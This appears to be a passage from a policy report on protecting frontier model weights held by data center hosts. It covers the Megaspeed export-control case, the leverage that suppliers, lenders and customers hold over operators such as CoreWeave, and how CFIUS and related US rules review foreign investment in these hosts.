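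There is also some doubt about when she stopped running the company. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, describes her as the chief executive when US and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025, about 19 months after her recorded departure as managing director. Other reports call her a former chief executive.

Reuters found that the same 29-year-old man was the only officer of Megaspeed's US and Australian affiliates. His listed home address was a newsagent's shop in a country town near Melbourne. His mother, who runs the shop, told reporters that he lived in Shanghai and had nothing to do with the company in Singapore. These details are consistent with his being a nominee director but do not prove it.

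Megaspeed's paper trail is thin for a business of its size. According to Liang, Bloomberg described the company as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and found that its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed's assets grew from about $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024. Its liabilities grew to nearly the same amount, so the shareholders' own money can have paid for very little of the hardware. The auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion, which means they found the accounts fairly presented but doesn't show that they traced the final owner.

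Some of the money may have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and intellectual property in June 2024 to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. If Speedmatrix broke certain promises, Apex would have a claim on those assets. A graph of shareholders would not include this tie.

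Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to buy chips. The pledge is consistent with a large loan, but it does not show how much money changed hands or who decided where the chips went.

US investigators have been looking at Megaspeed since 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless said in October 2026 that Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had been "normal and not unusual".

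Malaysia's trade ministry said that Speedmatrix imported the chips for use in rented data centers in the country, and it was still checking whether any had left illegally (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm to count its processors. A full count could show whether chips are missing, but not who had used the rest remotely.

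On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. The department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The next day, Singapore's prime minister said that police had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was no basis for prosecution (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed.

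Because the affiliates rule was suspended, the department had to name each company it wanted to restrict. Megaspeed's Australian affiliate is not among the seven it named. The rule would have covered the affiliate automatically, because its filings list the Singapore company as its shareholder. The rule would not have covered Alibaba through Apex, because restrictions on a company extend to its subsidiaries but not to its parent.

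## Suppliers, lenders, landlords and large customers

Alibaba's subsidiary holds a claim over Megaspeed's equipment, which may give it influence over the company without owning shares. Compute operators have many ties of this kind, because they buy their machines from other companies, borrow to pay for them and often rent their buildings. Each tie gives the other party some power over the operator, and that power usually grows in a dispute.

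| Tie | Power in normal times | Power in a dispute | Closest US rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier with remote maintenance access | Reads diagnostics, changes settings, installs updates | Withholds updates or switches equipment off | Commerce Department technology rule, procurement bans, FCC Covered List |
| Contractor on site | Enters rooms and learns the security routine | Withdraws staff, or keeps passwords and spare parts | None aimed at model weights |
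| Landlord | Enters to inspect and repair | Cuts services, ends the lease or locks the tenant out | CFIUS real estate rule, for foreign buyers and tenants near sensitive sites |
| Lender | Can veto new debt, mergers and asset sales | Demands full repayment and seizes collateral | CFIUS rule on loans, for foreign lenders |
| Chip maker that also invests | Decides who gets new chips first | Delays orders or stops support | None if the chip maker is American |
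| Dominant customer | Shapes what the host builds and when | Cuts orders or withholds payment | None if the customer is American |

### Equipment with remote access

Cooling units, power equipment and building-management software often stay connected to their manufacturers, whose technicians can diagnose a fault or update firmware (a device's built-in software) without visiting the site. Anyone who takes over the connection can do the same. In October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until stores had to discard stock, according to WilmerHale. A similar attack on a data center's cooling would shut down the servers but would not give anyone the weights. Remote maintenance of the servers carries more risk of theft because it can reach the small controllers that start and reconfigure them.

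One US concern is power inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that buildings use. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Its sources did not name the manufacturers. Reuters also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between the suppliers Sol-Ark and Deye.

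In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of products that pose an unacceptable security risk. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that listed products cannot get the FCC authorization that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Inverter models that already had authorization stay legal, so the listing does not require existing data centers to remove them.

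The listing applies to inverters from any foreign country, though lawyers widely assume that China is the target. A product is exempt if it meets a federal purchasing standard, which generally requires that it be made in the United States and that domestic components account for more than 65% of the cost. In August the government narrowed the definition to inverters that can both run in parallel with the public grid and accept wired or wireless remote communication. The definition also excludes some products that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. A data center's battery system may therefore fall under the listing if it can send power to the grid. An ordinary backup supply that never sends power to the grid is probably not covered, even if the maker can log in to it.

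The Commerce Department has a broader power over equipment, software and related services. Under its final rule (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024), it can examine a transaction in information and communications technology if a foreign adversary owns, controls, can direct or has jurisdiction over the company that designed, made or supplied the product. It can block the transaction or impose conditions if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Info Tech Import Review and Restriction Procedures Updated* lists the adversaries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

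The Commerce rule sets no minimum shareholding for control, so an adversary can have control through a dominant minority of the votes, seats on the board or a contract. The rule can also cover equipment sold under an American brand if a company in China makes it, because that company is under Chinese jurisdiction.

Commerce has used this power to end a supplier's access to products that customers already owned. In June 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it banned the US subsidiary of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States and from updating copies already in use. A similar order could stop a manufacturer from servicing a host's cooling system, but the host would then have to maintain the system without new firmware.

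The general rule is in force, but Commerce has to apply it case by case. The department's planned rule for cloud and data center products slipped on its agenda from November 2024 to September 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis could not tell whether the department still intended to issue it. The FCC has moved faster, and Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's listings raise serious questions about the Commerce office's purpose.

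The procurement bans are older and name particular companies. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and certain cameras and radios from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, including equipment from these companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. The law has barred federal agencies from buying this equipment since August 2019. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from signing contracts with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the government's work. Equipment that cannot redirect users' traffic or read their data is exempt.

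Section 889 requires a cloud provider with federal customers to check its network and perhaps its entrance cameras, but it does not apply to a host with no federal contracts. A later law will add restrictions on chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, from December 2027.

Hosts without federal customers still face the FCC's import restrictions, which have tightened this year. In June the FCC moved to extend its ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment (Deng, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*, 2026). In July it voted to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026).

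### Contractors and landlords

Electricians, cooling engineers and guards often work for outside contractors. They have badges, know when the site is short of staff, and may stand next to the machines unescorted. If the host stops paying, a contractor can withdraw its people. It can also refuse to hand over passwords for the systems it installed, which may leave the host unable to run its own building.

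US rules mostly don't cover these workers. The Commerce rule can cover a computer maintenance service from a company tied to a foreign adversary, but not a guard who works for an American security firm. The Justice Department's data program covers vendor agreements, but ordinarily not ones that expose only model weights.

Landlords usually keep a right to enter for inspections and repairs. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave, an American cloud company that rents out AI chips, leased all of its data centers at the end of 2025 and did not control how their owners ran them. It reviewed their security but could not promise that its reviews would prevent an attack. CoreWeave warns investors that an owner could end a contract, shut down a site, limit bandwidth or go bankrupt.

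Routine visits while the machines are running endanger the weights more than a lockout does, because visitors have chances to tamper with equipment that the tenant will go on using. In a lockout, the chips' working memory empties soon after the power goes off, and the landlord cannot read encrypted drives without the keys.

A separate CFIUS rule for real estate applies when a foreign person buys, leases or receives a concession to certain property (Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020)). The property generally has to be at a port or airport or near a listed military or government site. The foreign person must also gain at least three of four rights: to enter the property, to keep others out, to develop it, and to attach structures to it. Because the test depends on location, the rule doesn't cover a foreign landlord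 whose building is far from any listed site, even if the building holds a frontier model.

### Loans and the right to seize collateral

Lenders protect themselves with covenants, promises that limit what the borrower may do until it has repaid the loan. CoreWeave's covenants restrict new debt, mergers, acquisitions, the sale of certain assets and dealings with related companies. The company must also keep certain financial ratios within limits. If it breaks a covenant, lenders can demand immediate repayment, and those with claims on specific assets can start to seize them.

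CoreWeave relies on borrowing to operate and grow. It owed $21.6 billion at the end of 2025. That year it paid $4.4 billion in principal and interest, while its operations brought in $3.1 billion after most of that interest was paid. In the third quarter of 2026, net interest expense reached $846 million, or about 23% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

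A lender that seizes servers gets the hardware but, like a landlord, still has to get past the encryption. If it takes over the borrower instead, it gets running machines, administrator accounts and staff. This is closer to buying the company, and CFIUS treats it similarly.

An ordinary foreign loan is not by itself subject to CFIUS review, even if the borrower pledges its shares or assets as security. In an example from the rule, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, a company promises a foreign bank not to sell or pledge its main assets, and that covenant alone does not trigger a review.

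CFIUS may be able to review a loan that also gives the lender shareholder rights, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board. In another example, a foreign bank lends to a TID US business, meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The bank receives dividends and one of fifteen board seats, and CFIUS can review the loan even though the bank doesn't control the business. If a loan lets the bank appoint most of the board and decide important matters, CFIUS can review it as an acquisition of control, whatever business the borrower is in.

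For an ordinary loan, CFIUS accepts a case only when a default or similar event creates a significant possibility that the foreign lender will gain control of the borrower, or a stake with special rights if the borrower is a TID business. If the lender is in the business of making loans, CFIUS considers whether the lender has arranged to hand day-to-day control of the borrower to US nationals. Loans from a bank syndicate, a group of banks that lend together, can be exempt from review even after a default, for example if the foreign members cannot act without the majority consent of the US members.

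The real estate rule treats a default similarly. FindLaw's *Lending transactions* gives the example of a foreign bank about to take a building in a sensitive location from a borrower that cannot pay.

These rules suit a bank that only wants its money back. They are less suited to loans to a host, because the weights may have been on the host's machines for years before a default. A host that has breached a financial covenant in its loan needs the lender to waive the breach, and the lender can ask for information or a change of contractor in return. CFIUS may have nothing to review unless the new terms include rights typical of a shareholder.

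### CoreWeave's dependence on Nvidia and Microsoft

CoreWeave has told shareholders that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud. All of its AI processors came from Nvidia because its customers' contracts required it. CoreWeave therefore cannot easily change supplier in a dispute with Nvidia. It also has no long-term agreement that guarantees supply, and its suppliers can raise prices on short notice.

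CoreWeave's three largest suppliers accounted for 60% of its purchases in 2025, down from 90% in 2023. It may still depend on Nvidia as much as before, because several server makers can sell it machines with the same Nvidia chips.

Nvidia is CoreWeave's supplier, but also its investor and customer. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Under a separate order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, Nvidia buys cloud capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. The order reduces the risk that CoreWeave's machines will stand idle and gives CoreWeave another reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

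Microsoft has influence over CoreWeave because it supplied about 67% of the company's $5.1 billion revenue in 2025, up from the 62% that Fortune (2025) reported for 2024. Without Microsoft, revenue would have been about $1.7 billion, far below that year's debt payments. Losing Microsoft could therefore have led to a default and given the lenders much more power. CoreWeave acknowledges that customers can influence which features it builds and put pressure on its schedule.

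Long contracts limit that threat, and CoreWeave has been finding other customers. OpenAI has committed up to about $6.5 billion and Meta up to about $14.2 billion, in agreements that run into 2031. By the end of 2025, no customer made up more than 35% of the revenue CoreWeave had under contract but not yet earned, compared with 85% at the start of the year.

CFIUS, the Commerce rule and the procurement bans do not cover these two relationships, because Nvidia and Microsoft are American. Competition law might apply if either company abused its position, but it does not address whether a host can keep a tenant's weights safe.

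### Where to stop

If a screen counts only shares, a state-backed fund can gain influence over a host undetected by lending it money instead of buying stock, and asking for a veto over the choice of security contractor. CFIUS's definition of a covered control transaction includes a deal that could give a foreign person control "irrespective of the actual arrangements" in the contract (CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*), but one veto may fall short of control.

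Counting every tie, on the other hand, would exclude too many companies. CoreWeave would fail on several counts because it has landlords, lenders, a dominant customer and a chip supplier that relies on factories in Taiwan. Chinese parts alone could disqualify much of the industry. For example, servers exchange data over fiber using optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's supply in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in Kwon (2026), *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*.

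The FCC considered restricting these parts, and *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that large American cloud companies could bear the cost. Microsoft lobbied against a ban, and an industry group warned that one could halt data center construction (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*). Both have an interest in cheap parts, but the market share makes their concern credible. Kwon reports that the FCC left transceivers out of the equipment rule it completed in September, though it could still ban them later.

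The Covered List also shows how hard it is to restrict whole categories of equipment. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list expanded from particular suppliers to entire types of foreign technology. The FCC had to exempt some drones within two weeks of listing them, and the government changed its definition of inverters the month after they were listed.

A narrower test would count a supplier, lender or landlord from a country of concern if that party could enter the building, log in to the machines, shut them down or replace the managers. The revised inverter definition is a partial example, because it requires a remote connection as well as foreign production. Under this test, a small cooling supplier with a permanent login would matter more than a large supplier of steel racks.

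This approach takes more work than checking a share register, because a reviewer has to read private contracts and inspect the equipment. The parties can also agree to new rights once the review is over. The approach probably still suits hosts better than either extreme, because it covers the powers that could harm the weights without restricting most ordinary trade. A developer that fears commercial rivals as well as foreign states would have to apply it to American companies too, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

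## How CFIUS reviews investments in data center operators

A foreign investor that buys into an American data center operator may have to go through a CFIUS review. The Treasury secretary leads the committee, which has nine members from across the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The committee considers only national security, and it can attach conditions to a deal or ask the president to block it.

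### Foreign persons and the control test

CFIUS can review a deal only if the investor is a foreign person. The term covers foreign nationals, governments and companies, and any company that one of them controls. The law firm Pillsbury explains that CFIUS examines an investor's complete ownership chain, so a foreign buyer cannot avoid review by buying through a Delaware company.

CFIUS's test for control has no minimum ownership percentage. *§ 800.208 Control* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". This power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a contract or an informal agreement to act together. It counts even if the investor never uses it.

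The important matters include the budget, significant contracts, the choice of senior managers, the rules for handling secret technical information, and the hiring and firing of employees with access to sensitive technology. An investor that could decide these matters at a host would have most of the powers that could endanger a tenant's weights.

The regulation's examples show how small a controlling stake can be. A foreign fund with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, and an investor with 9% has control if it can also veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto over the sale of the whole company or the right to buy new shares to keep its percentage.

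In another example, two limited partners each hold 49% of a fund, and the general partner holds 2% and makes all the important decisions. Only the general partner has control. An American general partner can therefore usually invest money that is almost entirely foreign without making the fund a foreign person. But if the limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, they have control too.

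### Minority stakes in TID US businesses

For most US businesses, CFIUS can review a purchase of shares only if it could give a foreign person control. It has wider powers over a TID US business (short for technology, infrastructure and data). A stake of any size in such a business is open to review if it gives the investor at least one of the rights listed in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

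- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat or observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director;
- a part in substantive decisions about the business's critical technology, covered infrastructure or sensitive personal data, other than by voting shares.

For covered infrastructure, the technical information includes details of weaknesses in physical security and cybersecurity. A foreign investor that could read such a site's security audits would therefore meet the first test, even with a 1% stake and no board seat.

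Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the minority-stake rule, but CFIUS can still review deals that give them control. The 2020 rules in the Federal Register also cover certain changes in an existing investor's rights. An investor that gains a board seat years after buying its shares may therefore need a review even if it buys no more shares.

### When an AI data center operator is a TID US business

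ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* (2026) identifies three ways a data center can fall under these rules. Often none of the three applies to an operator that only rents out buildings and purchased chips.

| Route | What the operator must do | Usual position of an AI data center operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical infrastructure | Own or operate something on a fixed list | Outside, unless the site is at a submarine cable landing or contains other listed infrastructure |
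| Critical technology | Produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop it | Outside if it only buys and runs the chips |
| Sensitive personal data | Maintain or collect certain data, generally on more than a million people | Depends on whether it holds such data in a form it can read |

The infrastructure list appears to name data centers only once. The copy published by the law firm Vorys refers to a data center "collocated at a submarine cable landing point" or a similar cable facility. Most large AI campuses are far from these facilities. The list also includes internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and parts of the high-voltage power system. An operator could qualify by running one of these on its campus, but hosting model weights would make no difference.

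The list limits only the review of minority stakes. For takeovers, White & Case's *CFIUS FIRRMA Tool* gives a broader definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any system so vital that its loss would debilitate national security. CFIUS could apply that definition to a large AI data center. A bill introduced in May 2026 would require the federal cybersecurity agency to identify data centers that should be treated as critical infrastructure, but that would not by itself add them to the CFIUS list.

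Critical technology consists mainly of items under certain export controls. Nvidia qualifies as a TID US business because it designs advanced chips, but a company that only installs them does not. The Commerce Department's removal of its export classification for model weights in November 2026 probably eliminates one basis for requiring filings on investments in companies that develop advanced weights. It makes little difference to companies that only store and run weights developed by others. SpaceX, which both develops and hosts models, would remain a TID US business because it also builds export-controlled rockets.

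The personal data route is harder to predict. Encrypted data does not count if the business cannot decrypt it, so a landlord with no access to its tenants' files probably does not qualify, but a cloud provider that keeps readable health or financial records for millions of people probably does. Once a business qualifies by any of the routes, CFIUS can review an investment that gives a foreign investor a board seat, even if the government is mainly worried about the weights.

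A company that is unsure of its status cannot get a binding answer in advance. CFIUS opened a portal for questions in July 2026, but it still does not give advisory opinions on whether a deal is within its jurisdiction or needs a filing, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026).

### Voluntary and mandatory filing

Most filings are voluntary. Investors file because a cleared deal receives a "safe harbor", which generally prevents CFIUS from reviewing it again. If a deal hasn't been cleared, CFIUS can review it years after the purchase, and the investor may then have to sell a business it has already reorganized.

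CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody has filed. In 2025 it identified thousands, examined 90 closely, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). In two more cases the companies filed after CFIUS contacted them.

The eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing in two situations, both involving a TID US business. In the first, a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the business's votes, and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. CFIUS treats a parent's stake in its subsidiary as 100% for this purpose, so a government can't reduce its share by adding majority-owned companies between itself and the investor. For a fund run by a general partner, only the government's interest in the general partner counts, so a sovereign wealth fund can supply most of the money without triggering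 this requirement.

The second situation arises when the business makes or develops critical technology that it would need a US license to export to the investor. The license test also applies to anyone who holds at least 25% of the investor's votes. In the regulation's example, a foreign company buys an American manufacturer that could export its technology to the company's country without a license. The purchase still requires a filing because a quarter of the buyer belongs to a citizen of another country, and exports to that country would need a license.

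The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. The penalty for failing to do so can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

Under these rules, a foreign government could buy an entire data center operator without having to notify CFIUS, as long as the operator is not a TID US business. The committee could still review the takeover because it would give a foreign person control, but unless the buyer filed voluntarily, the committee would first have to find out about the deal.

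### The time limits

Investors can file either a declaration or a full notice. A declaration is a short form, typically no more than five pages, with no fee. After receiving one, CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin its own review or say that it cannot reach a conclusion.

A notice is much more detailed than a declaration. CFIUS has 45 days to review it and can take another 45 to investigate, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS investigates deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government unless it determines that they will not harm national security. If CFIUS refers a deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide.

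These stages add up to 120 days, but the clock starts only when CFIUS accepts the notice. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) advises investors to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal. Investors who need longer to negotiate can withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the clock.

Government shutdowns suspend CFIUS's review deadlines. Funding lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 froze some deadlines for a total of more than 120 days. Such a delay would have been costly for an operator that had promised a developer new capacity by a fixed date.

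### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS must base any condition or referral to the president on an analysis of the deal's risk, which covers threat, vulnerability and consequence. It defines threat as the foreign investor's intent and capability to harm national security, and vulnerability as the weaknesses that come with the nature of the US business. Consequence is the harm that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited those weaknesses.

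Suppose a foreign state-owned company wants 30% of a US cloud provider that runs a frontier model. The threat depends on the company's history, its government's aims and its ability to use a stolen copy of the weights. The vulnerability depends on what the provider's managers and technicians can access. The consequences of a theft could be serious if the state has enough chips to run the model. If a Canadian pension fund bought the same stake, the vulnerability would be identical, but CFIUS would probably see much less threat. CFIUS can therefore accept some foreign shareholders even in a provider that hosts sensitive weights.

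CFIUS must also find that other laws do not give the government adequate authority to deal with the risk. This condition should be fairly easy to meet for hosted weights, because few other laws address them.

In July 2026, CFIUS published a risk matrix with eight common categories of risk and examples of conditions that could reduce them. The "technology transfer" category describes a US business that owns or develops sensitive technology, which fits a model developer better than its host. The "information security" category covers a business that collects and maintains sensitive technical data, so CFIUS could probably apply it to a host without a new rule. "Critical infrastructure" and "supply assurance" come closer to the risk that an owner cuts off service.

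### Clearance, mitigation and presidential blocks

CFIUS clears a deal if it finds no unresolved risk. Otherwise, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions that lets the investment go ahead. When no conditions would be enough, the parties usually abandon the deal before it reaches the president. To block a deal, the president must have credible evidence that the foreign investor might act to harm national security. Presidents have blocked only 11 deals since 1990.

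In its annual report for 2025, published in August 2026, CFIUS gives these results:

| Type of filing | Result in 2025 | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | Total | 140 |
| | Subject to mandatory filing | 51 |
| | Cleared | 92 |
| | CFIUS asked for a full notice | 36 |
| | CFIUS could not reach a conclusion | 11 |
| Notices | Total | 207 |
| | Went to investigation | 114 |
| | Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
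| | Withdrawn, with the deal abandoned | 10 |
| | Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| | Presidential decision | 2 |

These rows overlap, and the totals count filings, so a deal appears more than once if the parties withdrew and refiled it. Kirkland & Ellis estimates that the 207 notices represented about 170 separate deals, and that about 16% of them ended in mitigation, abandonment or a presidential block.

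CFIUS puts the overall mitigation rate at 12% of notices. The law firm Covington (2026) gives about 8%, probably because its figure leaves out temporary measures and some of the conditions on abandoned deals.

Two declarations and six notices concerned companies in the category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. Some data center companies may appear under real estate or software instead, but the numbers are still small for an industry in which ArentFox Schiff expects about $1 trillion of US investment over five years. Much of that money comes from American investors or goes into new buildings, and CFIUS usually cannot review either kind of investment.

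A mitigation agreement for a data center operator could restrict who has access to the machines. CFIUS's examples of mitigation measures include limits on who may enter a facility or log in to its systems, government approval of visits by foreign nationals, use of approved suppliers, and outside audits. An agreement can also require approval before the investor increases its stake, or remove the investor's voting rights through a proxy agreement or voting trust.

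These conditions help only if someone checks that the company follows them. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, but made only 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. Covington attributes the fall mainly to staff losses, new duties and limits on travel. CFIUS also uses written reports and outside monitors, though these may be less likely than site visits to catch a technician who has kept an unauthorized login.

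With few exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, so a developer can't simply ask CFIUS whether its host's investors have gone through a review. The developer has to ask the host for proof of clearance and the terms of any agreement, and the host may need permission to share them.

### Hosting contracts, new buildings and leases

CFIUS reviews investments, so an ordinary hosting contract falls outside its review even if a foreign government already owns the host. An earlier clearance of the host's owner may also be out of date by the time the weights arrive. Suppose CFIUS approved a foreign stake in an operator that stored hotel bookings, and a frontier developer became the operator's main tenant two years later. The safe harbor would normally still protect the investor. CFIUS can reopen a cleared case for listed reasons such as a material misstatement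 or a serious breach of a mitigation agreement, but a new tenant is not one of them.

New data centers built by foreign companies are a larger gap. CFIUS can review the acquisition of an existing US business, but a foreign company that starts its own business (a greenfield investment) has not acquired one. The regulations give the example of a foreign company that arranges its own financing, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. A foreign operator could build a data center in the same way and then offer space to frontier developers.

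The exemption is narrower when the investor takes over part of a project. Bare land is not normally a business, but a half-built campus with staff, permits and customer contracts might be.

Leases often fall outside CFIUS's review of acquisitions for the same reason. A foreign company that rents an empty hall has acquired only space. CFIUS may treat a long lease as an acquisition if the tenant takes over an operating business and makes substantially all its decisions, as an owner would. The real estate rule can still cover an ordinary lease or a purchase of bare land, but only in certain locations.

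The Trump administration has said since February 2025 that it wants to close the gap for new buildings. According to the White House fact sheet on the America First Investment Policy, *President Donald J. Trump Encourages Foreign Investment While Protecting National Security* (2025), the government will strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments.

Eighteen months later this was still a plan. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, states that the administration "will seek, in consultation with Congress, to monitor certain 'greenfield' investments" with acutely high potential risks. Monitoring may not include the power to block investments, and the strategy does not name data centers. It also proposes to extend CFIUS's authority over critical technology, which could cover more model developers but not necessarily the companies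 that house their weights.

### The Known Investor Program

The same 2025 policy promised a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury began testing one in May 2025 with the Known Investor Pilot Program, in which frequent investors answer detailed questions before they have a deal to file. In February 2026, it asked for public comments on a full program. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that the Treasury expected to introduce the full program in 2027.

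Covington found that the pilot required a lot of time and information but had not yet made reviews noticeably faster or more predictable. The program does not change CFIUS's legal powers or time limits.

For data centers, the program could help CFIUS answer some questions about threat early, because an investor's owners and ties to other governments may stay the same from one deal to the next. CFIUS would still have to assess vulnerability for each deal, since that depends on the business the investor wants to buy. A fund that CFIUS trusts to own warehouses may still face a full review when it seeks a board seat at a company that hosts model weights.

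### How lawyers expect CFIUS to treat data centers

The law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects CFIUS to treat foreign investments in data centers and hosting companies as "presumptively sensitive". It also expects close scrutiny of small stakes that come with an observer's seat, information rights or access to the design of a system. It suggests that likely conditions include using approved suppliers and having US persons operate and administer the facility.

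Law firms have an interest in telling clients that they need advice, but Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS's work, has expressed similar concerns. He told a conference in June that AI was "top of mind" and included data centers among its risks (MLex, 2026).

According to Covington, the Justice Department, which usually leads reviews of businesses with a lot of personal data, has become less insistent on mitigation conditions when no party has close ties to China or another country of concern. It required them in 14% of the cases it led in fiscal 2025, less than half its average rate over the previous five years.

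These accounts are compatible if CFIUS now gives more weight to who the investor is. An allied-country fund with no Chinese partners may win approval with few conditions, while an investor with close Chinese ties could fail to get even a small stake in a data center. Allied investors still can't assume CFIUS will ignore deals they don't file, because Covington has seen numerous inquiries into such deals over the past year.

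## What past CFIUS cases show about computing, data and location

The buyer was Chinese or under Chinese control in nine of the 11 presidential orders against foreign deals listed by the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders know how CFIUS treats particular deals mostly from these orders, a few court opinions and the filings of publicly traded companies. These sources are a poor sample of its work because CFIUS keeps ordinary reviews confidential, so a deal usually becomes public because it went wrong or because a company had to tell its shareholders.

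Even the deals CFIUS stops often stay private. Kirkland & Ellis reports that in seven of the ten cases companies abandoned in 2025, CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the companies would not accept the ones it proposed. CFIUS did not name the deals, and it does not publish the terms of individual mitigation agreements. It may already have approved foreign investors in companies that host frontier models, with strict conditions or with none. The public cases therefore show what CFIUS is prepared to demand, but not how often. None of the best-known cases concerned the theft of model weights, so they apply to companies that host frontier models only by analogy.

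### Ralls and the wind farms near a Navy site

In 2012 Ralls, a Delaware company, bought four companies outright that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. Ralls belonged to two Chinese executives of the Sany Group, which makes wind turbines. At least one of the sites was close to a US Navy training range, and Ralls bought the companies without first asking CFIUS for approval.

*Order Regarding the Acquisition of Four U.S. Wind Farm Project Companies* (Obama, 2012) prohibited the purchase. The order cites "credible evidence" of a threat but does not describe it, so outsiders had to infer the concern from the location. Ralls had 90 days to sell the companies and 14 days to clear the sites of everything it had put there, including concrete foundations. Its staff could not enter the sites, and its owners could not supply Sany products to anyone else for use there. CFIUS could object to any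 buyer.

Ralls sued and partly won. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process of law. Ralls had not forfeited its property rights by failing to seek approval in advance. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not claim power to review the president's judgment about national security. The parties settled in 2015, so no court decided whether a response from Ralls could have changed the outcome.

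The ruling gives owners a hearing but has not made it much easier for them to keep their businesses. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American audiovisual equipment maker it had bought in 2020. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued. Kirkland & Ellis reports that a federal district court rejected the due process challenge by Suirui's parent and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward.

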